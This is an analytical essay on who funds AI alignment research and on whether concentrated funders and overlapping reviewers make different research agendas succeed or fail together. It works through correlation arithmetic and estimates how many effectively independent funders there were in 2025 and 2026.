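# Shared Funders and Grant Reviewers in AI Alignment Research: Do Different Agendas Reflect One Set of Bets?

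## Who decides which alignment research is funded

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Researchers mainly worry that a capable system might pursue goals nobody gave it and harm people in the process. AI companies do much of this work, and most of the rest depends on grants from a fairly small set of foundations, funds and government bodies.

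Alignment researchers take different approaches. *Interpretability* researchers study the numbers a trained neural network computes between input and output, to work out what it is doing and to predict or change its behaviour. *Theory* is the search for mathematical explanations of why training produces the behaviour it does, which might then support claims about systems that nobody has built yet. *Formal verification* is the practice, taken from software engineering, of proving that a program meets a written specification. For AI, the proof might cover the model itself or, more modestly, the code and hardware around it. *Empirical work on current models* means experiments on today's systems, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour or testing whether a monitor catches it. An *alignment agenda* is a line of research with its own account of how it would make AI systems act as intended. A *decider*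 is anyone whose judgment settles whether a project gets money.

### One proposal, from idea to money

Suppose a researcher in early 2025 wanted to detect when a language model is acting deceptively by building probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. An obvious place to seek funding was Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, a published call setting out what the funder wanted to pay for and how it would choose. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

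Open Philanthropy's staff had therefore judged the probe idea before the researcher started writing. In consultation with technical advisers, they had listed 21 research areas, starred their favourites and put a dagger beside those for which they would set a high bar. Monitoring a model's internal activity was on the list with neither mark. Entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence had a dagger. Formal verification was not on the list, though Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the call that the areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

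Open Philanthropy first screened applicants through a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Applicants who passed sent a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would usually be enough. Larger requests required more discussion, and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

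Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how such a decision is made. A program officer, who is an employee, investigates a proposal, typically for one to three months, and writes up a recommendation. A manager and senior leadership then approve or reject the grant. The published process includes no outside panel, so expert review comes mostly from the investigator and the colleagues who read the write-up. After approval, a partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation runs legal checks and pays the grant. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants went on to receive money, so in practice the internal approval decides what is funded.

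Sign-off has also become lighter. By September 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the primary investigator. One $10 million grant, to help a mathematician set up an institute, was approved 12 days after the first conversation. Certain senior staff can also make "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval. According to an older account, Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, these were capped at 10% of a program officer's grantmaking, and at least 90% had to be grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. This was a loose constraint, but it limited nine-tenths of the portfolio to grants that senior staff found plausible.

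The last decision is whether to renew a grant when the money runs out. The investigator usually checks in with the grantee about every six months, and a renewal request starts another investigation, which gives more weight to progress so far. For an organisation that depends on such grants, renewal may well matter more than the first award, since by then it has staff to lose.

Funders make many grants without a call for proposals. Coefficient Giving's staff find most of their grantees themselves. Other funders are even harder to approach. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives money in the field, lists one foundation that takes no unsolicited requests and another that leaves most proposals unanswered. At such funders, researchers are considered first by whether a program officer already knows them or thinks to contact them, and outsiders can't see who was never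 considered.

### Recommenders, panels and company research leads

Open Philanthropy has distinguished people-based giving, in which a funder finds individuals it trusts and defers heavily to them, from process-based giving, in which it sets criteria in advance and often combines the ratings of several reviewers. The route above is mostly people-based. Other funders mix the two differently.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. SFF allocates grants using ratings from part-time evaluators called recommenders. Before the main round, about 40 "Speculators", chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, screen applications. Each can approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and applicants who receive one are guaranteed a place in the main round. SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had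 received a quick grant, so Speculators have a good deal of influence over which applications are considered for funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve recommenders each drew up a marginal utility function for every application, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. They revised their curves as they discussed the applications with one another. Tallinn drew similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender. The process combined the two sets of curves into grant amounts, which Tallinn could then adjust. Past grantees who want more funding have to apply again, probably to different recommenders, because the recommenders change from round to round.

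The Alignment Project, a funding call run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), relies more on formal process. UK AISI's *How to apply* describes the steps. Officials check eligibility and assess a short expression of interest for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. A research sponsor then spends four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal, and a panel independent of the sponsors assesses the revised version. The project's co-funders may score applications by their own criteria. In the first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so most rejections came before the shortlist.

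An AI company can fund its own teams without a call for proposals or outside reviewers. Research leads propose work, and executives allocate staff and computing power. Executives can later end a project by reallocating those resources, much as an outside funder can by declining to renew a grant. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. Companies also support outside researchers on terms the companies set. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service and listed research directions its staff found promising.

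### From a few donors to a dozen organisations

Around 2015 the field had only a few donors. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute that year. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was starting to make grants in the area. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, followed in 2017, and SFF in 2019. The FTX Future Fund was a major funder for part of 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in November. Some grantees then had to return money.

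Growth since then has come from several directions. New private funds opened in 2023, and governments and AI companies began to put up money of their own. Open Philanthropy took on more outside donors, which Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives as the reason for the new name. In 2026 at least two more grantmakers launched, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed in favour of a successor. Manifund profiles thirteen funders, here in its rough order of money moved:

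| Funder | In one line |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Program officers recommend grants, mainly from the money of Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI; an OpenAI co-founder runs its AI resilience team |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, which moves most of its money by recommending grants to them |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit concerned with AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
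| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from over a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Part-time recommenders advise Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz as well |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, use one pool of evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund that the former portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded to fill urgent gaps |
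| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, which mostly supports academics |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes fast grants to newcomers, partly with Coefficient Giving's money |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund with money from the technology investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | Public platform for donors and regrantors, people with a budget to grant on their own judgment |
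| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, for early-stage projects |

### Money, judgment and error

Moskovitz appears three times in that table and Tallinn twice. This overlap alone does not show that the field has made one big bet, because that inference conflates three conditions that may not occur together.

Money is concentrated when a few funders pay for most of the work. Judgment is concentrated when a few people's opinions determine most of the grants, regardless of whose money it is. Error is correlated when the people deciding make similar mistakes across many grants, overrating or overlooking the same kinds of project.

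Tallinn was the only funder in SFF's 2025 round, but the recommenders disagreed widely about what to fund. The three in the "Freedom" track accounted for $1,561,000 of the recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, while the six in the main track accounted for $46,000. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, the main track accounted for $1,423,000 and the Freedom track for $77,000. The tracks had different briefs, and the amounts also reflect Tallinn's own inputs, so the gaps overstate how much the recommenders disagreed.

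Separate funders can also rely on the same judgments. Lightcone Commons lets each of its funders keep full control of their giving, but makes it easy to defer to its evaluators. If most funders defer, the same evaluators will guide how several fortunes are spent. A count of backers can mislead for the same reason. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research group FAR.AI named five principal supporters and took their number as a strong vote of confidence. That is reasonable if all five examined the work separately, but the number is much weaker evidence if some were reassured by the others' support.

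Funding decisions can be concentrated among a few people without all resting on the same mistake. A single decision-maker can back agendas based on opposite beliefs, precisely because one of those beliefs must be wrong. Coefficient Giving does something similar with AI timelines. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its thematic teams hedge across different timelines. However, a dozen decision-makers with separate budgets can all make the same mistake if they learned the subject from the same people. Coefficient Giving says that many of its staff are active in, or personally close to, organisations and communities that benefit from its work. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and they bring useful information as well as conflicts of interest. They can lead to correlated errors if people also pick up their beliefs through them.

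A *shared assumption* is a belief that several agendas, or the decisions to fund them, depend on. One possible example is that powerful AI will come soon and through deep learning. If that is false, experiments on today's language models and methods for reading their internals could both lose much of their value, even if a grant database lists them as very different kinds of work.

A crash in AI share prices could shrink many funders' budgets at once, though it would not mean their grants were mistaken. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of safety money to AI companies' stock-market listings, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI.

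The first question is whether alignment agendas that look different depend on beliefs held by the same funding decision-makers, so that the agendas tend to succeed or fail together. The second is whether the way funders choose projects strengthens this dependence. The second question matters because agendas can also fail together for reasons unrelated to grantmaking, for example if alignment is too hard to solve in the time available. A mistake shared by funders can also lead them to reject worthwhile proposals, which leaves no failed project to examine.

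To judge whether different agendas reflect one set of bets, readers would first need to know how strongly shared judgments link the agendas' outcomes, since a weak link between a few agendas may hardly matter. They would also need to know how many independent funders remain after tracing regranted money to its source, how often the same people review for several of them, and which beliefs applicants must accept to meet the published criteria. Research on grant review, mostly from other sciences, bears on how far reviewers agree and whether they mark down new or rival ideas. Access to models and computing power also matters, because a project with a grant may still be unable to run without them. Government money is a check on private funders' judgment only if the officials who spend it reach their own view instead of relying on the same advisers.

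## How one shared judgment can link the success of separate agendas

A funder's beliefs about AI affect how many agendas rest on a particular assumption, compared with how many could work if that assumption is false. They can do so through selection, steering and survival. Those beliefs don't alter how AI develops, so an agenda that rests on a false assumption would struggle with or without a grant.

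### From a funder's belief to a portfolio

*Selection*, in which a funder backs only proposals that pass the same test, can reshape a field without anyone changing their mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2022), a paper on industry funding, uses the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that such funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting any particular scientist. Researchers start out with different methods, companies support those whose methods already suit them, and those researchers then produce more of the evidence. Most alignment funders have no product to defend, but the mechanism does not require a bad motive. If the main funders doubt that theory can help in time, there will be few theorists, even if all of them remain honest.

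*Steering* happens when applicants tailor their proposals to a funder's known tastes. In a survey of scientists who had received Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme for Covid-19 research, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, according to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). The question was hypothetical and covered only one group of grantees, and people may overestimate how boldly they would act. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied behaviour instead, using data on targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even to a marginally different topic. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the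 size of the call.

Both findings could be right if funders mostly influence which of several nearby projects a researcher proposes. Funders may steer researchers more in alignment than in biomedicine, since a young researcher with a laptop has less to abandon than a professor with a laboratory. Lewars (2026) offers some anecdotal support for this kind of influence in *Two Coefficient Givings Beat One Twice as Big*, recalling strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars, who runs a donor advisory and a small fund, acknowledges a conflict of interest in arguing for more funders.

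An agenda's survival depends on renewed funding. Suppose a funder makes ten varied first grants and two years later renews the four that its staff find most convincing. The remaining portfolio may be quite uniform, and the four renewed grantees will train people who propose similar work.

O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, modelled this kind of growth in a community of 100 laboratories, some cautious and some risk-taking. Cautious projects succeeded 80% of the time, and each success earned one unit of credit. Risky projects succeeded less often, but each success earned between 2 and 20 units, depending on the simulation. In each round, an old laboratory closed and one with a lot of credit produced a successor. Risk-taking could spread because a few risky laboratories did extremely well, but it lost out when successors could not inherit their parent's success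 rate. The model has no funder, and O'Connor offers it as an account of how conservatism could arise, so it can only suggest what to look for. In alignment, an agenda whose methods a new employee can learn and repeat on the next AI model might outgrow one that relies on a single theorist's insight, even if funders valued them equally.

Early grants can also bring later ones without showing that the work was better. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that UK applicants who won an early-career grant went on to attract more research income, but found no other difference in academic output across the sample as a whole. (Women who won did gain more citations and influence than women who did not.)

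### Five agendas and one assumption

Suppose a funder supports five agendas and thinks each has a 20% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

Now suppose all five agendas need the same assumption to hold, for example that powerful AI will work much like today's language models. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%.

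A reviewer who assessed the agendas one at a time would give each a 20% chance of success whether or not they shared the assumption. Those estimates could be accurate, but the reviewer would miss the difference between the two cases without asking what would make several agendas fail at once. Adding more agendas that share the assumption also helps surprisingly little. Ten independent agendas would have an 89% chance of at least one success, while ten that shared the assumption would have just under 50%, and adding more could not raise that chance above 50%.

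The funder could instead replace two of the five with agendas that work only if the assumption is false, each with the same 20% chance overall. This does better than independence:

| Five agendas, each with a 20% chance | No success | At least one | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 67% | 6% |
| All need the assumption | 54% | 46% | 16% |
| Three need it, two need it to be false | 29% | 71% | 3% |

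The expected number of successes is one in every row. The last column gives a reason not to treat correlation as bad in itself. The funder should prefer the portfolio in which all the agendas share the assumption if making AI safe required three of them to succeed, and the split portfolio if one success would be enough.

Many safety plans treat methods as backups for one another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme cases for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

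They then compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three techniques that rely on the same standard training process shared almost all their weaknesses: training a model on human ratings, training it on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The weaknesses were more complementary for debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, an interpretability method that alters a model's internal activity. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalised from their alignment training in dangerous ways. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

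Dung and Mai rightly call this analysis exploratory. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as free of the risks of deception and collusion, but in their text they say it may be prone to both. Their ticks and crosses also can't show how correlated the techniques' failures are, because two techniques with the same weakness may fail at different levels of AI capability. Still, I expect most research portfolios to resemble the second row of the table above more than the first.

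### How many independent agendas the five are worth

The correlation between two agendas' outcomes is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. In the shared-assumption example, any two agendas both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. Independent agendas would both succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The difference, 0.04, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of a single outcome, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives a correlation of 0.25.

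The *effective number* is the number of equal, independent units that would give the same spread as the correlated ones. The average of n independent outcomes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Setting that equal to the variance for m independent outcomes and solving for m gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

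The five agendas are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5 independent ones. In the split portfolio, the average correlation is −0.05, so the five agendas are equivalent to 6.25 independent ones.

When the correlation ρ is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 4 in this example. *Odds Law* (2026) illustrates the limit with a committee of a thousand people whose votes have a correlation of 0.1. Their combined vote is about as steady as that of ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

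The formula matches only the spread, so it gives only rough estimates of anything else. For example, two and a half independent agendas would have a 43% chance of at least one success, but the true figure is 46%. The formula also uses an average correlation, which can hide two clusters of agendas that are strongly correlated within each cluster but only weakly correlated between them.

The same formula applies to the people who judge proposals. Shared mistakes among grant reviewers are hard to measure because nobody knows the right score for a proposal, but researchers have measured them among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families classify 1,000 text items, and used the majority label from 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2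 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on two other sets of items the best member beat the panel.

Language models may well have more in common than human reviewers do, so the figure of 2.2 shouldn't be applied to grant panels. The result for unanimous verdicts is probably more general. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong in about one case in twenty million. With an underlying correlation of 0.2, this happened in about one case in 2,000, and with 0.5, in about one in 66. When every decider likes a project, counting them as independent can therefore give far too much confidence in it.

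### What goes into a reviewer's score

Agendas can also disappoint together without sharing a technical assumption, simply because the same person overrated them. It helps to split a review score into four parts:

score = true value + severity + pattern error + chance.

*Severity* is a reviewer's general tendency to score high or low. *Pattern error* is a consistent tendency to overrate or underrate one kind of proposal, such as mathematical theory. *Chance* is error that would have been different on another day. These correspond to level, pattern and occasion noise in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors.

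A reviewer's severity does little harm when one person scores every proposal, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. When different people score different proposals, severity makes the outcome depend on who reads which proposal, though a funder with enough scores from each reviewer can correct for it. Chance errors tend to cancel out over many proposals. Pattern error also cancels out if reviewers have different biases, but not if the same person reviews all the proposals of one kind.

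Suppose one reviewer scores ten similar theory proposals. Ignoring severity, assume that pattern error and chance error each have a standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical error) of 1. The reviewer's pattern error is the same for all ten proposals, so only the chance error averages out, and the average error has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/10) = 1.05. If ten different reviewers each score one proposal, both errors average out and the standard deviation falls to √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.45.

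Using ten reviewers instead of one doesn't make any single decision more accurate, because the error on each proposal has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, in both cases. But when one reviewer scores all ten proposals, the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.5, so they add up across the portfolio. By the formula above, that reviewer's ten scores are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

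Hiring more reviewers helps less if they learned the subject from the same people. If the ten reviewers' pattern errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the standard deviation of their average error would be 0.81, much closer to the result for one reviewer than you would expect from ten. They would also agree with one another more. Hesselberg and colleagues make the related point that very high agreement could mean reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss. Agreement alone therefore can't show whether a panel is accurate or shares a bias.

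### Telling shared evidence from shared error

Funders and reviewers may agree because the evidence is good. Many people who backed deep learning ten years ago agreed partly because they were reading the evidence correctly, and a funder who insisted on dividing money equally among all the rival approaches would have spent a lot of it on weaker ones. I think this is the most serious objection to treating agreement as a warning sign, and it applies to each of the calculations above. They show the effect of correlation if the shared belief might be wrong, but they don't estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

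Concentrated funding can also bring expertise and speed, because a large funder can keep technical specialists on staff and act without waiting for co-funders. But Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work in the area for a year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. This is some evidence that another funder would have found little more to support. But if staff used the same judgment in that search as in their ordinary grantmaking, they might have missed the same projects again.

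Four tests can help to tell which kind of agreement it is.

Comparing scores recorded before a discussion with those given after it can help show whether grant reviewers judged independently. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see one another's, and that the group's accuracy can suffer. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) shows that talking first can affect the precision of a combined forecast even when the experts are unbiased and equally well informed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders revise their funding curves as they talk, so their first drafts would be better evidence of independence than their final ones. If the drafts already matched, the discussion didn't produce the agreement, although common training still might have. If the recommenders only converged afterwards, the reason might be deference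 or a fact that only one of them had known, and asking what changed their minds could help distinguish the two.

Three funders or reviewers might favour the same interpretability group for different reasons: one reran its experiments, another had supervised its staff, and a third had tested its tool on a new model. Their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among three people who all read the same adviser's report. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats overlap as a general problem in weighing expert opinion, since experts who share information are partly repeating it. People can also invent separate reasons for a view they picked up from the same place. Asking each of them in advance what result would change their mind makes this harder.

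Checking whether funders' forecasts come true is the best test of their judgment in principle, but it is slow, and correlation between agendas makes it slower. If a funder correctly gave each of five independent agendas a 20% chance of success, all five would still fail about a third of the time. If the agendas all shared the assumption in the example, all five would fail 54% of the time. Fifty grants that rest on one belief about AI may come close to being a single test of that belief. Forecasts about intermediate results, such as whether a deception probe will still work on next year's models, would give an answer sooner.

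In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that better AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some of this research independently. One admission, on a subject the funder chose, can't establish how often that funder is wrong, but it does show that a second funder avoided at least part of the mistake.

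**Do outsiders with the same evidence agree?** A funder could show past proposals to competent people outside its network, without revealing its decisions, and see which they would support. Carson tested something similar in biomedicine by asking active researchers to choose between hypothetical projects. Unlike funding agencies, the researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. Applying their preferences to a process like that of the US National Institutes of Health would have changed the marginal funding decisions for 10% of projects. It matters why outsiders disagree, because the researchers may have been more willing to take risks without seeing any factual error in the agencies' choices. Outsiders also make systematic errors. A machine learning professor might dismiss a theory of superintelligence out of habit.

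None of these tests is decisive, and a group that shares a mistake could pass one or two of them. I would put most weight on outsiders' judgments and on forecasts, because the other two tests can't rule out a bias people acquired before they looked at the proposals.

### Spreading bets or backing the best ones

An agenda with a low chance of success can add as much as one with a higher chance if its success is only weakly correlated with that of the other agendas. In the five-agenda example, the fifth agenda raises the chance of at least one success by only 2.6 percentage points, because when it succeeds, another agenda usually does too. An agenda that works only if the assumption is false would add as much with an overall chance of success of 2.6%. A reviewer who ranked proposals by their individual chances would put it far below the fifth agenda, which has a 20% chance. Dung and Mai similarly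 conclude, without these numbers, that research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions, even over more reliable ones.

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds some support with a simulation of scientists exploring possible projects with money from a central funder. When there were many possible projects, allocation that included some random choice did significantly better than peer review. The result depended on the number of possible projects, and alignment researchers don't know how many their field has.

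The case for concentrating depends mostly on how sure the funder is of the shared assumption. Suppose the assumption is 90% likely to be true, with everything else unchanged. The fifth agenda then adds 4.7 points. To match it, the rival agenda would need a 47% chance of success in the worlds where the assumption is false, compared with about 5% in the original example. A funder with good reason for that much confidence should mostly back its best bets. Some agendas also need a full team and a lot of computing power before they produce anything, so dividing a budget too finely could leave all of them too small to work. But the 90% is itself a judgment, and people who share a mistaken assumption are likely to share confidence in it too.

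Lewars lists other drawbacks of adding large funders. New grantmakers have less experience, may hire from the same pool of people, and sometimes fund the same thing twice. They can also make it easier for a harmful project to find money, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, a single funder backs it 10% of the time. With five independent funders, the chance that at least one backs it is 41%, by the same arithmetic that makes at least one success more likely when agendas are independent.

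Lewars replies that a handful of professional funders who compare notes would largely avoid the curse. That seems right, but if they compare notes too early, they can lose the independence that made the extra funders worth having. They could keep more of it by each recording a verdict before discussing the projects that any of them thought might do harm.

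## Counting the independent sources of money

Trace, a grant database run by Manifund, lists more than 800 funders of AI safety. That count gives a one-time small donor the same weight as a foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so it is almost useless for measuring how concentrated the funding is. A more useful count weights each funder by its share of the money.

Economists measure concentration in a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number:

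m = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where s₁ is the first funder's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. This is the effective number from the previous section, for funders who are independent but unequal. (If each funder's error has variance σ², the average weighted by money has variance σ² times the sum of the squared shares, which has to equal σ²/m.) Four equal funders count as 4. If one of them gives 85% of the money and the others 5% each, they count as about 1.4.

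### From thirteen funders to about three

The amounts below come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026, and many are estimates. They cover AI safety as a whole, including policy work and training programmes.

| Funder | 2025, $m | Share | 2026 (expected), $m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
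| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
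| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

For 2025, Coefficient Giving's squared share is 0.722² = 0.522, and the other seven funders with money in that column add only 0.019, for a total of 0.541. Dividing 1 by that total gives about 1.8, so the money was about as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal funders.

For 2026, the squared shares are 0.292 for Coefficient Giving, 0.018 for the OpenAI Foundation, 0.012 for Longview and 0.008 for the other ten combined. They add up to 0.330, which gives about 3.0 effective funders. As long as Coefficient Giving supplies 54% of the money, the number can't exceed 3.4, even if thousands of tiny independent donors replace the other twelve funders.

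The rise from 1.8 to 3.0 depends heavily on forecasts. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it said in June that it was finalising, and without its $250 million the 2026 figure falls to 2.4. In August Manifund expected Longview to move $350 million instead of $200 million, which would raise the 2026 figure to 3.3. Gaps in the 2025 column also exaggerate the change. Astralis gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and if $20 million of that fell in 2025, the 2025 figure would be 2.0.

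The table leaves out governments and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, so it measures concentration only among the funders an outside researcher might approach.

### Grouping the money by donor

Some of the rows share a donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures, his and Cari Tuna's foundation, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Moskovitz also put $29.03 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, compared with Jaan Tallinn's $34.10 million. The launch post for Lightcone Commons tentatively listed about $5 million from Moskovitz for its first round.

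Moving those two sums into Coefficient Giving's row raises it to $1,034 million, or 55.8% of the total, and lowers the effective number from 3.0 to about 2.9. Merging Tallinn's contributions to the two smaller funds makes no visible difference. The extra money is small compared with what Moskovitz and Tuna already give through Coefficient Giving, even though the same names appear behind more than one funder.

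This regrouping exaggerates their share by treating everything Coefficient Giving spends as theirs. In 2025 other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed across all its causes. If many separate donors likewise supplied a fifth of its AI money in 2026, there would be about four effective donors, but the same staff would still recommend the grants. The count by donor is therefore more useful for judging what happens if one fortune shrinks than for judging the risk of errors of judgment, where the count by institution is more relevant. Even the count by institution assumes that each one decides independently.

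### Why published totals disagree

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Its technical safety grants were much smaller, at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If both sets of figures use the same definitions, more than half of the 2025 money went to security, training and other ways of building the field. The $157 million is the better starting point for looking at alignment agendas alone, but Manifund's table doesn't separate out technical work for the other funders, so there is no effective number for technical work alone.

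The $409 million in the table is the sum of two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead gives 2.0 effective funders for 2025. For 2026, the public lists undercount its grants. When Manifund checked them in the autumn, they showed about $287 million and omitted most of the year's money, including Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

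Annual totals of commitments can also mislead because they include the full amount of a multi-year grant in one year, although the recipient will spend the money over a longer period. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrusted AI systems, and $68 million over three years for the forecasting group Epoch AI.

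Regranting can cause the same money to be counted twice. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*, a third-party copy of a grant record, shows that Open Philanthropy gave the research group FAR.AI $12 million in June 2024 to make grants of its own. A database that included both that grant and FAR.AI's awards would credit the same money to two funders. BlueDot's grants raise a similar problem, since Coefficient Giving gave the organisation $25.6 million over three years. Double counting hardly affects the table as a whole, since deleting BlueDot's row leaves the 2026 figure at 3.0, but it could make a small agenda with one backer appear to have two or three.

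### One grant behind a list of five supporters

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced the funding for 2025 and listed five supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the industry-backed AI Safety Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). FAR.AI said this "diverse funding base" would help it stay independent.

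One grant reportedly made up most of FAR.AI's money. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, another third-party copy, lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in September 2025. If FAR.AI's total was $30 million, that grant was 96% of it, and the five supporters were equivalent to 1.1 equal-sized funders. If the total was $35 million, they were equivalent to about 1.5. Coefficient Giving's share may have been larger, because the record also mentions earlier support in April 2025.

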